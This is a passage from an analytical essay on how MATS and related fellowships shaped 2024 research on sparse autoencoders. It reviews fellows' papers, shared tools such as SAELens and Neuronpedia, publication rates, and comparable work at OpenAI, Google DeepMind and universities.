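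Bloom therefore asked his two main donors whether he could switch to SAEs, and checked with Nanda, "who supported the shift". By the time of the update he had been working on SAEs for about two months, which puts the switch in November 2023. Anthropic's paper was then a few weeks old, and Nanda's remote training began on November 20. By Bloom's account, he proposed the switch and Nanda approved it. But Bloom was about to work under Nanda, or had just started, and would have known that the switch was likely to please him.

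Bloom had studied computational biology, and his research question came from comparing SAEs to DNA sequencing. An organism should survive if biologists sequence its DNA, print a copy and put it back. Similarly, a model should work as well as before if researchers replace its activations with an SAE's reconstruction, but in practice it performed worse. Under Nanda's supervision, Bloom was studying what the reconstruction left out and whether SAEs systematically misrepresented the rest.

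Bloom could probably have done some of this without MATS. He took neither its funding nor its flight reimbursements, and he had a grant from another funder, Lightspeed, for six more months. MATS gave him Nanda's supervision and a reason to publish, because Nanda expected fellows to turn their projects into academic papers. The program therefore did more to expand his work than to start it. Bloom was also asking donors to accept a change of plan, so he had a motive to make SAEs sound promising. But he wrote soon after making the choice, and he was open about how little his earlier project had achieved.

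Extra money for computing could still make a difference. Training one SAE on GPT-2 small took him about 12 hours at $3 an hour, or $36. A set of 12 cost $432, not counting failed runs or experiments with different settings. He thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year might be too small by a factor of two to five.

In principle, Sharkey gave fellows more say in choosing their projects. His stream description on MATS's page cites Anthropic's paper and places Cunningham's project in the previous round, so he almost certainly wrote it for winter 2023–24. He asked each applicant to propose a project because he thought mentoring worked best when fellows were driven to pursue their projects, which often meant choosing the direction themselves. He expected that inventing a topic would neither help nor hurt an application on average. But most of his own examples involved dictionary learning,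 such as applying it to audio or vision models or checking whether a network really uses the features this method finds, so applicants could still see which topics he was ready to supervise.

Arthur Conmy, another mentor, said that he worked with SAEs a lot but did not require fellows to. Most of the mentors' influence may have come from already using SAEs and knowing which problems were open, so they rarely had to assign the method.

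For most fellows, the only evidence is the finished work. Adam Karvonen's MATS profile, for instance, does not explain why he began evaluating SAEs. In his guide, Nanda praises a paper by Connor Kissane, Rob Krzyzanowski and colleagues for showing that SAEs could help with problems previously out of reach, but he does not mention who suggested the project. In MATS's closing survey, one unnamed fellow praised a mentor's advice on "preferred research directions" and said that working alone would have led to much less valuable research. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, liked the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved. MATS did not say which streams the two fellows were in, so neither comment shows how fellows came to choose SAEs.

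## What fellows published and built

Published papers fill some of the gaps in MATS's surveys, because authors often state who suggested a project and who paid for it. Eight works from May 2024 to March 2025 cover most of the ways fellows used sparse autoencoders. Seven have authors who took part in MATS, and the eighth came from LASR Labs.

### Attention layers

Cunningham's team had worked mainly on the residual stream and Anthropic's on an MLP layer. Neither had focused on attention layers, which move information between words in a transformer. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. One head can do several unrelated jobs, so heads are hard to interpret for much the same reason as neurons.

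Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained an SAE on it, closely following Anthropic's recipe. Each latent's direction dᵢ then divides into slices, one per head. The relative length of a slice gives a rough measure of how much head k contributes to latent i:

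hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

In a layer with two heads, a latent whose slices had lengths 0.8 and 0.6 would owe 0.8/1.4, or 57%, to the first head.

They did this for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and judged 30 random latents from each layer by hand. On average 80% seemed interpretable, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three layers. They also measured how well the model predicted text using the reconstructions. On a scale from 0% for removing a layer's output to 100% for leaving it intact, the scores ranged from 76% to 99%. An SAE for one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, did somewhat worse, with 75% on this scale and 66% of latents interpretable.

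Rob Krzyzanowski then examined the ten latents most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related to one another for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

The SAEs also helped explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where it predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the model uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they could not tell what the signal was. Three SAE latents suggested that the signal depends on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

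Kissane and colleagues checked this without using SAEs. They took activations from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they inserted these activations into two key layers, the model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. This experiment confirmed the idea that came from the SAE, so readers can accept the result without trusting the SAE.

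Nanda suggested the original idea, according to the paper's list of contributions. His reading guide had left unclear who chose the subject. Kissane and colleagues write that SAEs were already widely used and that applying them to attention layers was not their main contribution. MATS and the LTFF both supported parts of the work. None of the LTFF's seven published grants for continuing winter projects mentions SAEs, so the fund probably paid for more SAE research than its grant descriptions suggest.

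### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. A researcher who wants to know how a latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it may have to trace the effect through thousands of neurons, and the answer changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

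loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z is the list of the transcoder's latent strengths, and λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. Once transcoders have replaced two MLP layers, the direct contribution of latent i in the earlier one to latent j in the later one is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that the earlier latent adds and eⱼ is the direction that the later latent detects. Only zᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 1.5 when its strength is 3 and nothing when it is silent, but the 0.5 is the same for every text. Researchers can therefore learn something about how the layers behave in general from the weights alone.

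Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and rated their interpretability without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's, a difference too small to favour either method. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active latents. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used it for both, so the comparison may have been unfair to SAEs.

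They also tried to interpret individual latents without seeing any text that activated them. They traced one latent in GPT-2 small back to surnames, years, semicolons and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The examples that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess. This was a harder test than looking for a pattern in the examples from the start, but the team carried out fewer than ten such studies.

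The idea for transcoders came from outside the fellowship. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had proposed something similar without exploring it in detail, and Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues credit a discussion with Joshua Batson of Anthropic for prompting their project. Both fellows, Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, had a grant from AI Safety Support, which paid MATS stipends, and MATS lists transcoder research among the papers from its winter 2023–24 round. Dunefsky also had money from the LTFF. Chlenski had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, so he could probably have done research that year without MATS. But people around Nanda and at Anthropic had a considerable influence on the choice of subject.

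The method later spread well beyond that group. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied it to models trained on biological data.

### Testing against known answers

Researchers had no list of true features to compare an SAE with, so they usually judged it by how accurately it rebuilt activations and how sensible its latents looked. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) instead tested SAEs on a task for which they could say what the model needed to know. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and predicts the other. The model needs the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they first appear.

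They found a direction for each value of these facts by averaging. For "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all prompts where this was true and subtracted the average over all prompts. To change John to Paul, they subtracted John's direction from an activation and added Paul's. They called the set of directions a supervised dictionary because it relied on labels, which an SAE does not have.

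Makelov and colleagues evaluated dictionaries by whether the model could still do the task using their reconstructions, whether changing a few latents could change a chosen fact, and whether the latents had clear meanings that matched their effects. The supervised dictionary did well. Its edits led to the same prediction as swapping in the real activations more than 80% of the time. SAEs the team trained on task prompts had interpretable latents but gave less control.

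SAEs trained on general web text did even worse, and often needed changes to 32 or more latents before an edit had a clear effect. They did about as well as autoencoders that the team trained on the task with decoder directions fixed at random. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so other SAEs might have passed. Even so, the result was an early warning, and Korznikov and colleagues were still comparing SAEs with random baselines in 2026.

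The team also described feature occlusion. When an activation contained two facts and one had a slightly larger magnitude, the SAEs learned clear latents for that fact and largely missed the other. As the researchers reduced the stronger fact's magnitude, they found more latents for the weaker one.

Makelov and colleagues thank "SERI MATS", the programme's earlier name, which suggests that they joined before winter 2023–24. Their grants came from AI Safety Support and Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cited their work the following month.

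### Feature absorption

In summer 2024, the LASR Labs team under Joseph Bloom found that a latent can seem to have a clear meaning yet fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced this to hierarchical features, where one is active only if another is. For example, a feature for the word "short" is active only when a feature for words beginning with S is also active.

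The usual penalty causes trouble because it depends on the total strength of the active latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions a and b, at right angles and of length one, and both are active with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has a total strength of 2. It could instead point the "short" latent along (a + b)/√2, which also has length one, and switch off the "starts with S" latent whenever the word is "short". A strength of √2, or about 1.41, then reproduces the same activation with a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the "short" latent has absorbed part of the more general feature.

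They first produced it on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the team made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one did, the common feature's latent did not activate on exactly the inputs that contained both.

The team then looked for the same fault in Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma 2 models. One latent identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", while a latent specific to "short" did. The direction of the "short" latent aligned only weakly with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent activated about five times as strongly as the general one usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.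 When the team removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

To measure how common this was, they built a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, to recognise first letters from the activations. The absorption rate is the number of tokens where another latent had taken over, divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents, and changing these settings did not remove it.

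The measure is conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It covers only spelling, and in Gemma 2 2B it works only up to layer 17. But the artificial example and the mathematical argument are quite general, so absorption probably affects many other feature hierarchies. This matters for safety because someone using a latent to detect deception would need to know that it does not miss particular kinds of deception.

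### No single right dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes to test whether a sufficiently large one would find the true list of a model's features, as many researchers had hoped. Such a list would be unique and complete, and none of its features would break down into others.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the two SAEs already represented much the same thing, and the researchers can swap the matching latents instead. For GPT-2 small, latents usually improved reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with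 an SAE half its size, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

Making the dictionary larger creates another problem. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they capture no additional information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each direction. A latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

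The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its decomposition of them is incomplete. The study also covered just two language models and no very large SAEs. Still, the study is strong evidence against training larger dictionaries until the right one appears. Leask and colleagues advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, or to look for a different method.

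### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

Two of the same researchers, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, also worked to improve SAE training. OpenAI's TopK design avoids the usual sparsity penalty by keeping a fixed number k of latents for each input, but some inputs need more latents than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to a whole batch of n inputs, keeping the n × k strongest activations wherever they occur.

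Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, the first with latent strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the second with 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps the two largest from each input, which are 9 and 8 from the first and 3 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest in the whole batch, which are 9, 8 and 7 from the first and 3 from the second, still an average of two per input. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead, so the result for one input does not depend on the others in its batch.

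BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It used a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others. It also outperformed DeepMind's JumpReLU design on GPT-2 small, but the results on Gemma were mixed. The gains were in accuracy and convenience, and the researchers did not test whether people found its latents easier to interpret. These gains were enough for others to adopt the method, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it for every SAE in its experiments.

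Absorption needed a different remedy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. The smallest contains only the first latents in the list, the next contains those and some more, and so on. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

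loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and αL is a small extra term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

The earlier example shows why this helps. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the large one also contains the "short" latent. For the word "short", the activation is a + b. If absorption has switched off the general latent, the small dictionary outputs zero, and its squared error is ‖a + b‖² = 2. If the general latent stays on, the small dictionary outputs a, and its squared error is ‖b‖² = 1. The large dictionary can reconstruct the activation exactly in both cases, so the total loss is lower when the general latent stays on.

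For Gemma 2 2B, the team used five nested dictionaries ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The table gives the results with an average of 40 active latents.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The slightly worse reconstruction is acceptable for most purposes, since much of the standard SAE's advantage came from splitting and absorbing general features. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that these faults came from the training objective and were not fundamental to SAEs. Their evidence supports this for absorption, but not for every fault. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run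 to the next.

MATS lists Bussmann and Leask, who wrote the BatchTopK paper with Nanda, as fellows, and the paper thanks the programme for facilitating the work. Bussmann also wrote the Matryoshka paper with Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and others. MATS lists Karvonen as a fellow but not Nabeshima. It does not give dates for Bussmann and Leask, but they were probably fellows in summer 2024, since an early version of their meta-SAE research appeared that year. AI Safety Support helped fund both the BatchTopK and Matryoshka projects, and Lightspeed Grants also contributed to the Matryoshka project.

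### SAEBench

By late 2024, researchers had a growing number of SAE designs and no agreed way to compare them. To address this, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced eight measures in *SAEBench* (2025) and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. The measures include how well latents match simple concepts, whether removing a latent affects only the intended concept, how often absorption occurs and whether an SAE can help a model forget chosen information.

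Designs that scored better on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity were not reliably better in practice. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on these measures but separated concepts much better, and their advantage grew with dictionary size.

MATS lists Karvonen, Can Rager and David Chanin as alumni. Karvonen and Rager led the project and trained the SAEs, and Chanin worked on the absorption measure that his LASR team had introduced. Nanda and Samuel Marks supervised, and Matthew Wearden of the MATS staff helped manage the project. Karvonen also co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, which relied on these measures, so the same small group proposed a design and built the test on which it did well. The absorption result is more convincing because a different team had introduced that measure earlier.

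### Extending and testing the method

| Work | Date | Programme | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | May 2024 | MATS, probably before winter 2023–24 | Tested SAEs against known answers |
| Kissane and colleagues | June 2024 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Extended SAEs to attention layers |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | June 2024 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Developed transcoders |
| Chanin and colleagues | September 2024 | LASR Labs, summer 2024 | Discovered and measured absorption |
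| Bussmann and colleagues | December 2024 | MATS, probably summer 2024 | Improved TopK |
| Leask and colleagues | February 2025 | MATS fellows, no programme named | Tested whether SAEs find basic units |
| Bussmann and colleagues | March 2025 | MATS, probably summer 2024 | Reduced absorption |
| *SAEBench* | March 2025 | MATS alumni | Compared designs |

Half of these works extend or improve sparse autoencoders and half test them, but none introduced the method. The extensions clearly started from other people's ideas: Nanda suggested the attention project, Anthropic researchers had described something like transcoders, BatchTopK modifies OpenAI's design, and Matryoshka SAEs adapt a form of nested training from other machine learning research. The tests were more original. Chanin's team was the first to name absorption, and stitching and meta-SAEs gave researchers new ways to compare dictionaries.

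In these tests, fellows whose mentors had encouraged them to study SAEs produced some of the most damaging evidence about the method in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers were simply caught up in their mentors' excitement, though a person can be excited about a method and still find its faults.

Nanda is an author of seven of the eight works and Bloom of four. The common-source explanation predicts this repetition, but their names would recur even if hundreds of other people were writing similar papers elsewhere, because these are prominent works from programmes where they supervised many of the SAE projects.

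In experiments on Gemma, the Matryoshka team compared their SAEs with six other designs. Anthropic developed one, OpenAI one and DeepMind two. MATS fellows developed BatchTopK, and Karvonen and Rager helped develop the sixth, although possibly not as a fellowship project. Counting Matryoshka, people with MATS ties therefore contributed to three of the seven designs.

### SAELens, Neuronpedia and released SAEs

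Fellows may have had more influence through software than through any one paper. Chanin and colleagues credit SAELens, a code library for training, loading and studying SAEs, to Bloom, Curt Tigges and Chanin. Johnny Lin started the website Neuronpedia in 2023, and Bloom later worked on it with him. Users can look up a latent there and see the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely.

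Small Manifund grants had supported Bloom and Neuronpedia before either turned to SAEs, and Nanda later directed money to SAELens. MATS reported that one fellow from its spring 2024 extension, almost certainly Bloom, had co-founded Decode Research, where both Bloom and Tigges worked.

Without such tools, a newcomer had to collect activations, write the training code, train an SAE and build a way to inspect it before asking a research question. Bloom's estimate of his computing costs does not include the weeks of programming. With a released SAE, the newcomer could start by looking at its latents in a web browser.

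The fellows' own papers relied on shared tools. Kissane and colleagues thank Lin for adding their SAEs to Neuronpedia, which helped them interpret latents quickly. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Bloom for advice on using and extending SAELens. The absorption team used SAELens for its tests on artificial data and Gemma Scope for most of its tests on real models. Training 200 SAEs would have cost $7,200 at Bloom's price of $36 each, and that price was for a model less than one-fifteenth the size of Gemma 2 2B. A team of newcomers could hardly have done the study in one summer if DeepMind had not released Gemma Scope.

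Many fellows also released their work. Kissane and colleagues published the weights of every SAE they trained, Bussmann and colleagues published code for BatchTopK, and the SAEBench team released its whole collection. Others quickly built on these releases. For example, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used the Matryoshka team's code for its experiments on artificial data.

Researchers who used a shared SAE also inherited its faults. Bloom had trained his SAEs for GPT-2 small on passages of up to 128 tokens. When another researcher tried them on longer passages, they performed much worse, and the two spent some time looking for a bug before Logan Riggs found the explanation. Bloom was surprised and planned to train on longer passages. A newcomer who downloaded the SAEs without reading that discussion might have blamed the method or built a result on a failing SAE.

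Fellows did not supply all of this infrastructure. Marks released dictionaries and training code in 2023, and the SAEBench team adapted its training algorithms from his library. A company released Gemma Scope. Still, the fellows' role largely fits the enlargement explanation, because they took an idea that others had published and made it easier to use. People who never applied to MATS also benefited, and a count of fellows' papers leaves out that benefit.

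### How many fellows published

MATS reported that about 75% of fellows in its extension phase, which ran from April to July 2024, had published their results as a paper, blog post or codebase. It reported that 57% had peer-reviewed work, but described that figure in two incompatible ways.

| MATS's wording | Meaning for 36 fellows |
|---|---|
| Of those who published, 57% had work accepted at a conference | About 15 people, or 43% of the group |
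| Of all the fellows, around 57% published a peer-reviewed paper | About 20 people |

Neither version mentions workshops, which usually accept papers more readily than the main conference does. The BatchTopK paper, from a later round, was a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and it is unclear whether MATS would have counted such a paper. The later survey and interviews reached only 18 people, so the percentages may not describe all 36. The percentages cover every research subject, with no separate figure for SAEs.

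A 75% publication rate is high for people who were mostly new to research. But these were the fellows most likely to publish, because MATS had accepted 36 of 50 applicants for the extension based partly on their research plans. MATS did not report outcomes for the other 14. If half of them published without the extension, it would look much less important than the 75% suggests.

The timing is better evidence that the extra months mattered. NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May, and papers for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability were due a week later. The papers on attention layers and transcoders came out in June. Both grew out of the winter round, whose main phase had ended in March with most fellows still far from publishing. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work outsiders could easily assess. Kissane and Krzyzanowski had already described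 their early results in blog posts, so the ideas would probably have become public without the extension, but in a less complete form.

### Fellows' share of SAE papers

Calculating fellows' share of SAE research requires an independently compiled list of that research. *Sparse Coding*, a page in the Shallow Review's survey of technical AI safety research, lists 43 outputs on SAEs and related methods. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on the subject full time.

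The count below includes any output with Bussmann, Leask, Karvonen, Rager or Chanin as an author. MATS names these five as fellows or alumni in its entries for BatchTopK, Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench. The wider counts also include outputs by three MATS mentors who worked on SAEs.

| Authors counted | Outputs | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five fellows or alumni | 7 | 16% |
| Nanda | 12 | 28% |
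| Any of the five, or Nanda, Conmy or Sharkey | 16 | 37% |

The 16% is a minimum, because other authors on the list may have been fellows. Including Hoagy Cunningham, an author on one of the listed Anthropic papers, would raise the count to eight, but he wrote that paper as an Anthropic employee. The original seven have the same problem, since an alumnus may have written a paper long after leaving the programme.

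The 37% figure probably overstates the fellowships' share of these papers, because mentors also work with colleagues and doctoral students. One of Nanda's 12 papers is a study of sparse probing, and the list does not show whether his coauthors had any link to MATS. But the true share could also be higher than 37%, because fellows with other mentors could have written some of the remaining 27 papers.

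By any of these counts, most of the outputs have no identified tie to the fellowships. Still, five people contributed to seven papers, or 16% of the list, which is a remarkable concentration in a field of 50 to 100 people. Nanda co-authored six of the seven. This pattern suggests that the fellowships enlarged the surge more than that they created it. It also fits transmission if fellows made up a large enough share of the field.

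However, the list is seriously limited as evidence about the surge, because it omits the 2024 papers on attention layers, transcoders, supervised dictionaries and absorption, and most of its entries date from the end of that year or later. By then SAE research had spread widely, so fellows probably produced a smaller share of it than in early 2024. The clearest prediction of the creation explanation is about those early months, when a handful of papers from one stream could have been a large part of all published SAE research.

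## Sparse autoencoder work outside the fellowships

The SAE research that companies, universities and open groups did in 2024 is more useful than the Shallow Review's list for estimating how much would have remained without MATS. A project is a fairly clear case of work independent of the fellowships if none of its authors had been a fellow or fellowship mentor. It is a mixed case if a mentor helped lead the team or a former fellow worked on it, since a fellowship may then deserve part of the credit.

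### OpenAI's TopK autoencoders

OpenAI's June 2024 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is the clearest of the large cases. None of its nine authors has an identified tie to a fellowship, and its acknowledgements list no outside funding.

The team wanted to train much larger SAEs than most earlier researchers had. One obstacle was that latents tend to die, meaning they stop responding to anything. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in the team's tests. The researchers therefore started each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. They then trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, and only 7% of the latents died, leaving almost 15 million alive. Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive.

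The team also fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. With 32 active latents, a dictionary of about a million latents gives an error of 0.157 + 0.199, or about 0.36. A dictionary sixteen times as large reduces the error to 0.100 + 0.199, or about 0.30. The second term does not depend on the dictionary size n, so by this formula the error with 32 active latents cannot fall below about 0.20.

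Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4 the amount grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as much text. Each token also takes about ten times as much computation to process, so the whole run takes about 45 times as much. No fellow with a few thousand dollars for computing could have done this study. Even the largest SAE was still far from a full account of GPT-4. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with that SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

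The team drew on earlier work, none of which came through a fellowship. It took its baseline from Bricken and colleagues and the TopK rule from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. It cited a 2016 project by one of its members, Gabriel Goh, as one of the earlier signs that SAEs were promising.

The OpenAI team thanked Cunningham, Riggs, Sharkey and Nanda for discussions. Nine months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had thanked three of its members: Leo Gao for comments on a draft, and Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu for advice on experiments. These conversations may have saved both sides some time. But OpenAI had its own staff and computers, a published baseline, and an old method that suited the problem, so it would very probably have produced much the same paper without MATS.

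### Google DeepMind's designs and Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind is a mixed case, because Nanda helped lead its SAE research and Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, did much of the work. The team's first new design came out in April 2024. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to correct the bias that makes an ordinary SAE underestimate strengths, as when the earlier example gave 1.5 instead of 2. They split the encoder in two. One part, the gate, decides whether a latent is active, and the other estimates its strength:

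fᵢ = ReLU(estimateᵢ) if gateᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strengths down. In tests on three language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary ones for similar accuracy. They took up to 50% more computing power to train, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. Most of the improvement came from learning better directions, and only a small part came from correcting the strengths. Twelve raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from, and found no clear difference in interpretability.

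Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gate with a simpler rule called JumpReLU. Each latent outputs zero when its input is below a threshold and the full input when it is above. Suppose interference gives a latent an input of 0.3 when its feature is absent, and the input is 2 when the feature is present. An ordinary ReLU lets both through. Subtracting 0.3 from every input removes the false signal but also cuts the true one to 1.7. A threshold of 0.5 correctly gives 0 and 2. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were more accurate than Gated ones with the same number of active latents, and at least as accurate as OpenAI's TopK.

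The team then used this design in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The SAEs cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately. The project used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up more than 20 million gigabytes.

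The designs owe little to the fellowships. For Gated SAEs, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues took their baseline mostly from Anthropic's 2023 paper. Rajamanoharan developed both designs, the first after discussions with his colleague Lewis Smith, and neither man has an identified fellowship tie. Nanda's part in the April paper was writing an appendix, editing, and helping to lead the project. He already worked at DeepMind, so the team would still have had him and its computers without MATS. Sharkey is one link to the fellowships, since he and his co-author Wright had drawn attention to the underestimated strengths in a paper. But the problem follows from a well-known property of the penalty, and Glen Taggart found a similar remedy in parallel, so the DeepMind team would probably have noticed the problem anyway.

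Fellows had more influence on Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs at the point in the layer that Kissane's team had used, and included a set of transcoders based on Dunefsky and Chlenski's work. Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges helped build the online demonstration on Neuronpedia. DeepMind intended the release for researchers outside industry who could not afford to train so many SAEs, and MATS fellows were a large and familiar part of that audience. Without the fellows, DeepMind might still have trained the SAEs for its own use, but it would have had less reason to train such a complete set or to publish it.

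### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the best-known academic project of the period, came out in March 2024, while the winter fellows were still at work. It used SAEs to find the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Three of the six authors were at Northeastern University, one was at MIT, one at the Technion in Israel, and Can Rager was independent.

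They treated each latent as a part of the model and estimated how much it affected a chosen output. For the phrase "The teacher", the output might be how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. The estimate compares the latent's strength in that phrase with its strength in "The teachers":

effect ≈ gradient × (strength in "The teachers" − strength in "The teacher")

The gradient is how much the output changes per unit of the latent's strength. Suppose a latent for singular nouns has a strength of 3 in the first phrase and 1 in the second, and its gradient is −0.4. Its estimated effect is −0.4 × (1 − 3) = 0.8, so changing this latent would move the model towards "are". The method estimates this effect for every latent and keeps the latents whose estimates are above a threshold. The calculation also includes the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, as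 a separate term, so that its effect is counted too.

On grammar tasks in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the SAEs, because each error term, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, can contain a lot of information.

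They also reported a practical result of a concreteness that few SAE papers of the period matched. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They read through the 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched these off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. After further training on the original biased data, it reached 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

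Marks and colleagues closely followed Anthropic's 2023 training recipe. Logan Riggs, from Cunningham's team, helped train the SAEs. MATS lists Rager as an alumnus, although he appears in the paper as an independent researcher with Manifund regrants. This makes the project a mixed case, but only mildly, because it had an academic home and experienced academics among its authors.

The paper was less clearly independent of philanthropy than of the fellowships. Open Philanthropy gave one grant to Samuel Marks and a joint one to David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, so it was supporting both MATS and some of the main work outside it. The paper would probably have appeared if donors had cut only the fellowships, but it might not have if they had stopped funding this kind of research altogether.

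### EleutherAI

EleutherAI is an open research group, not a training programme, but it is an imperfect comparison because Cunningham's 2023 project was partly an EleutherAI project. Cunningham and his co-authors also thanked Nora Belrose for discussions, and Belrose became one of the main people behind EleutherAI's later SAE work.

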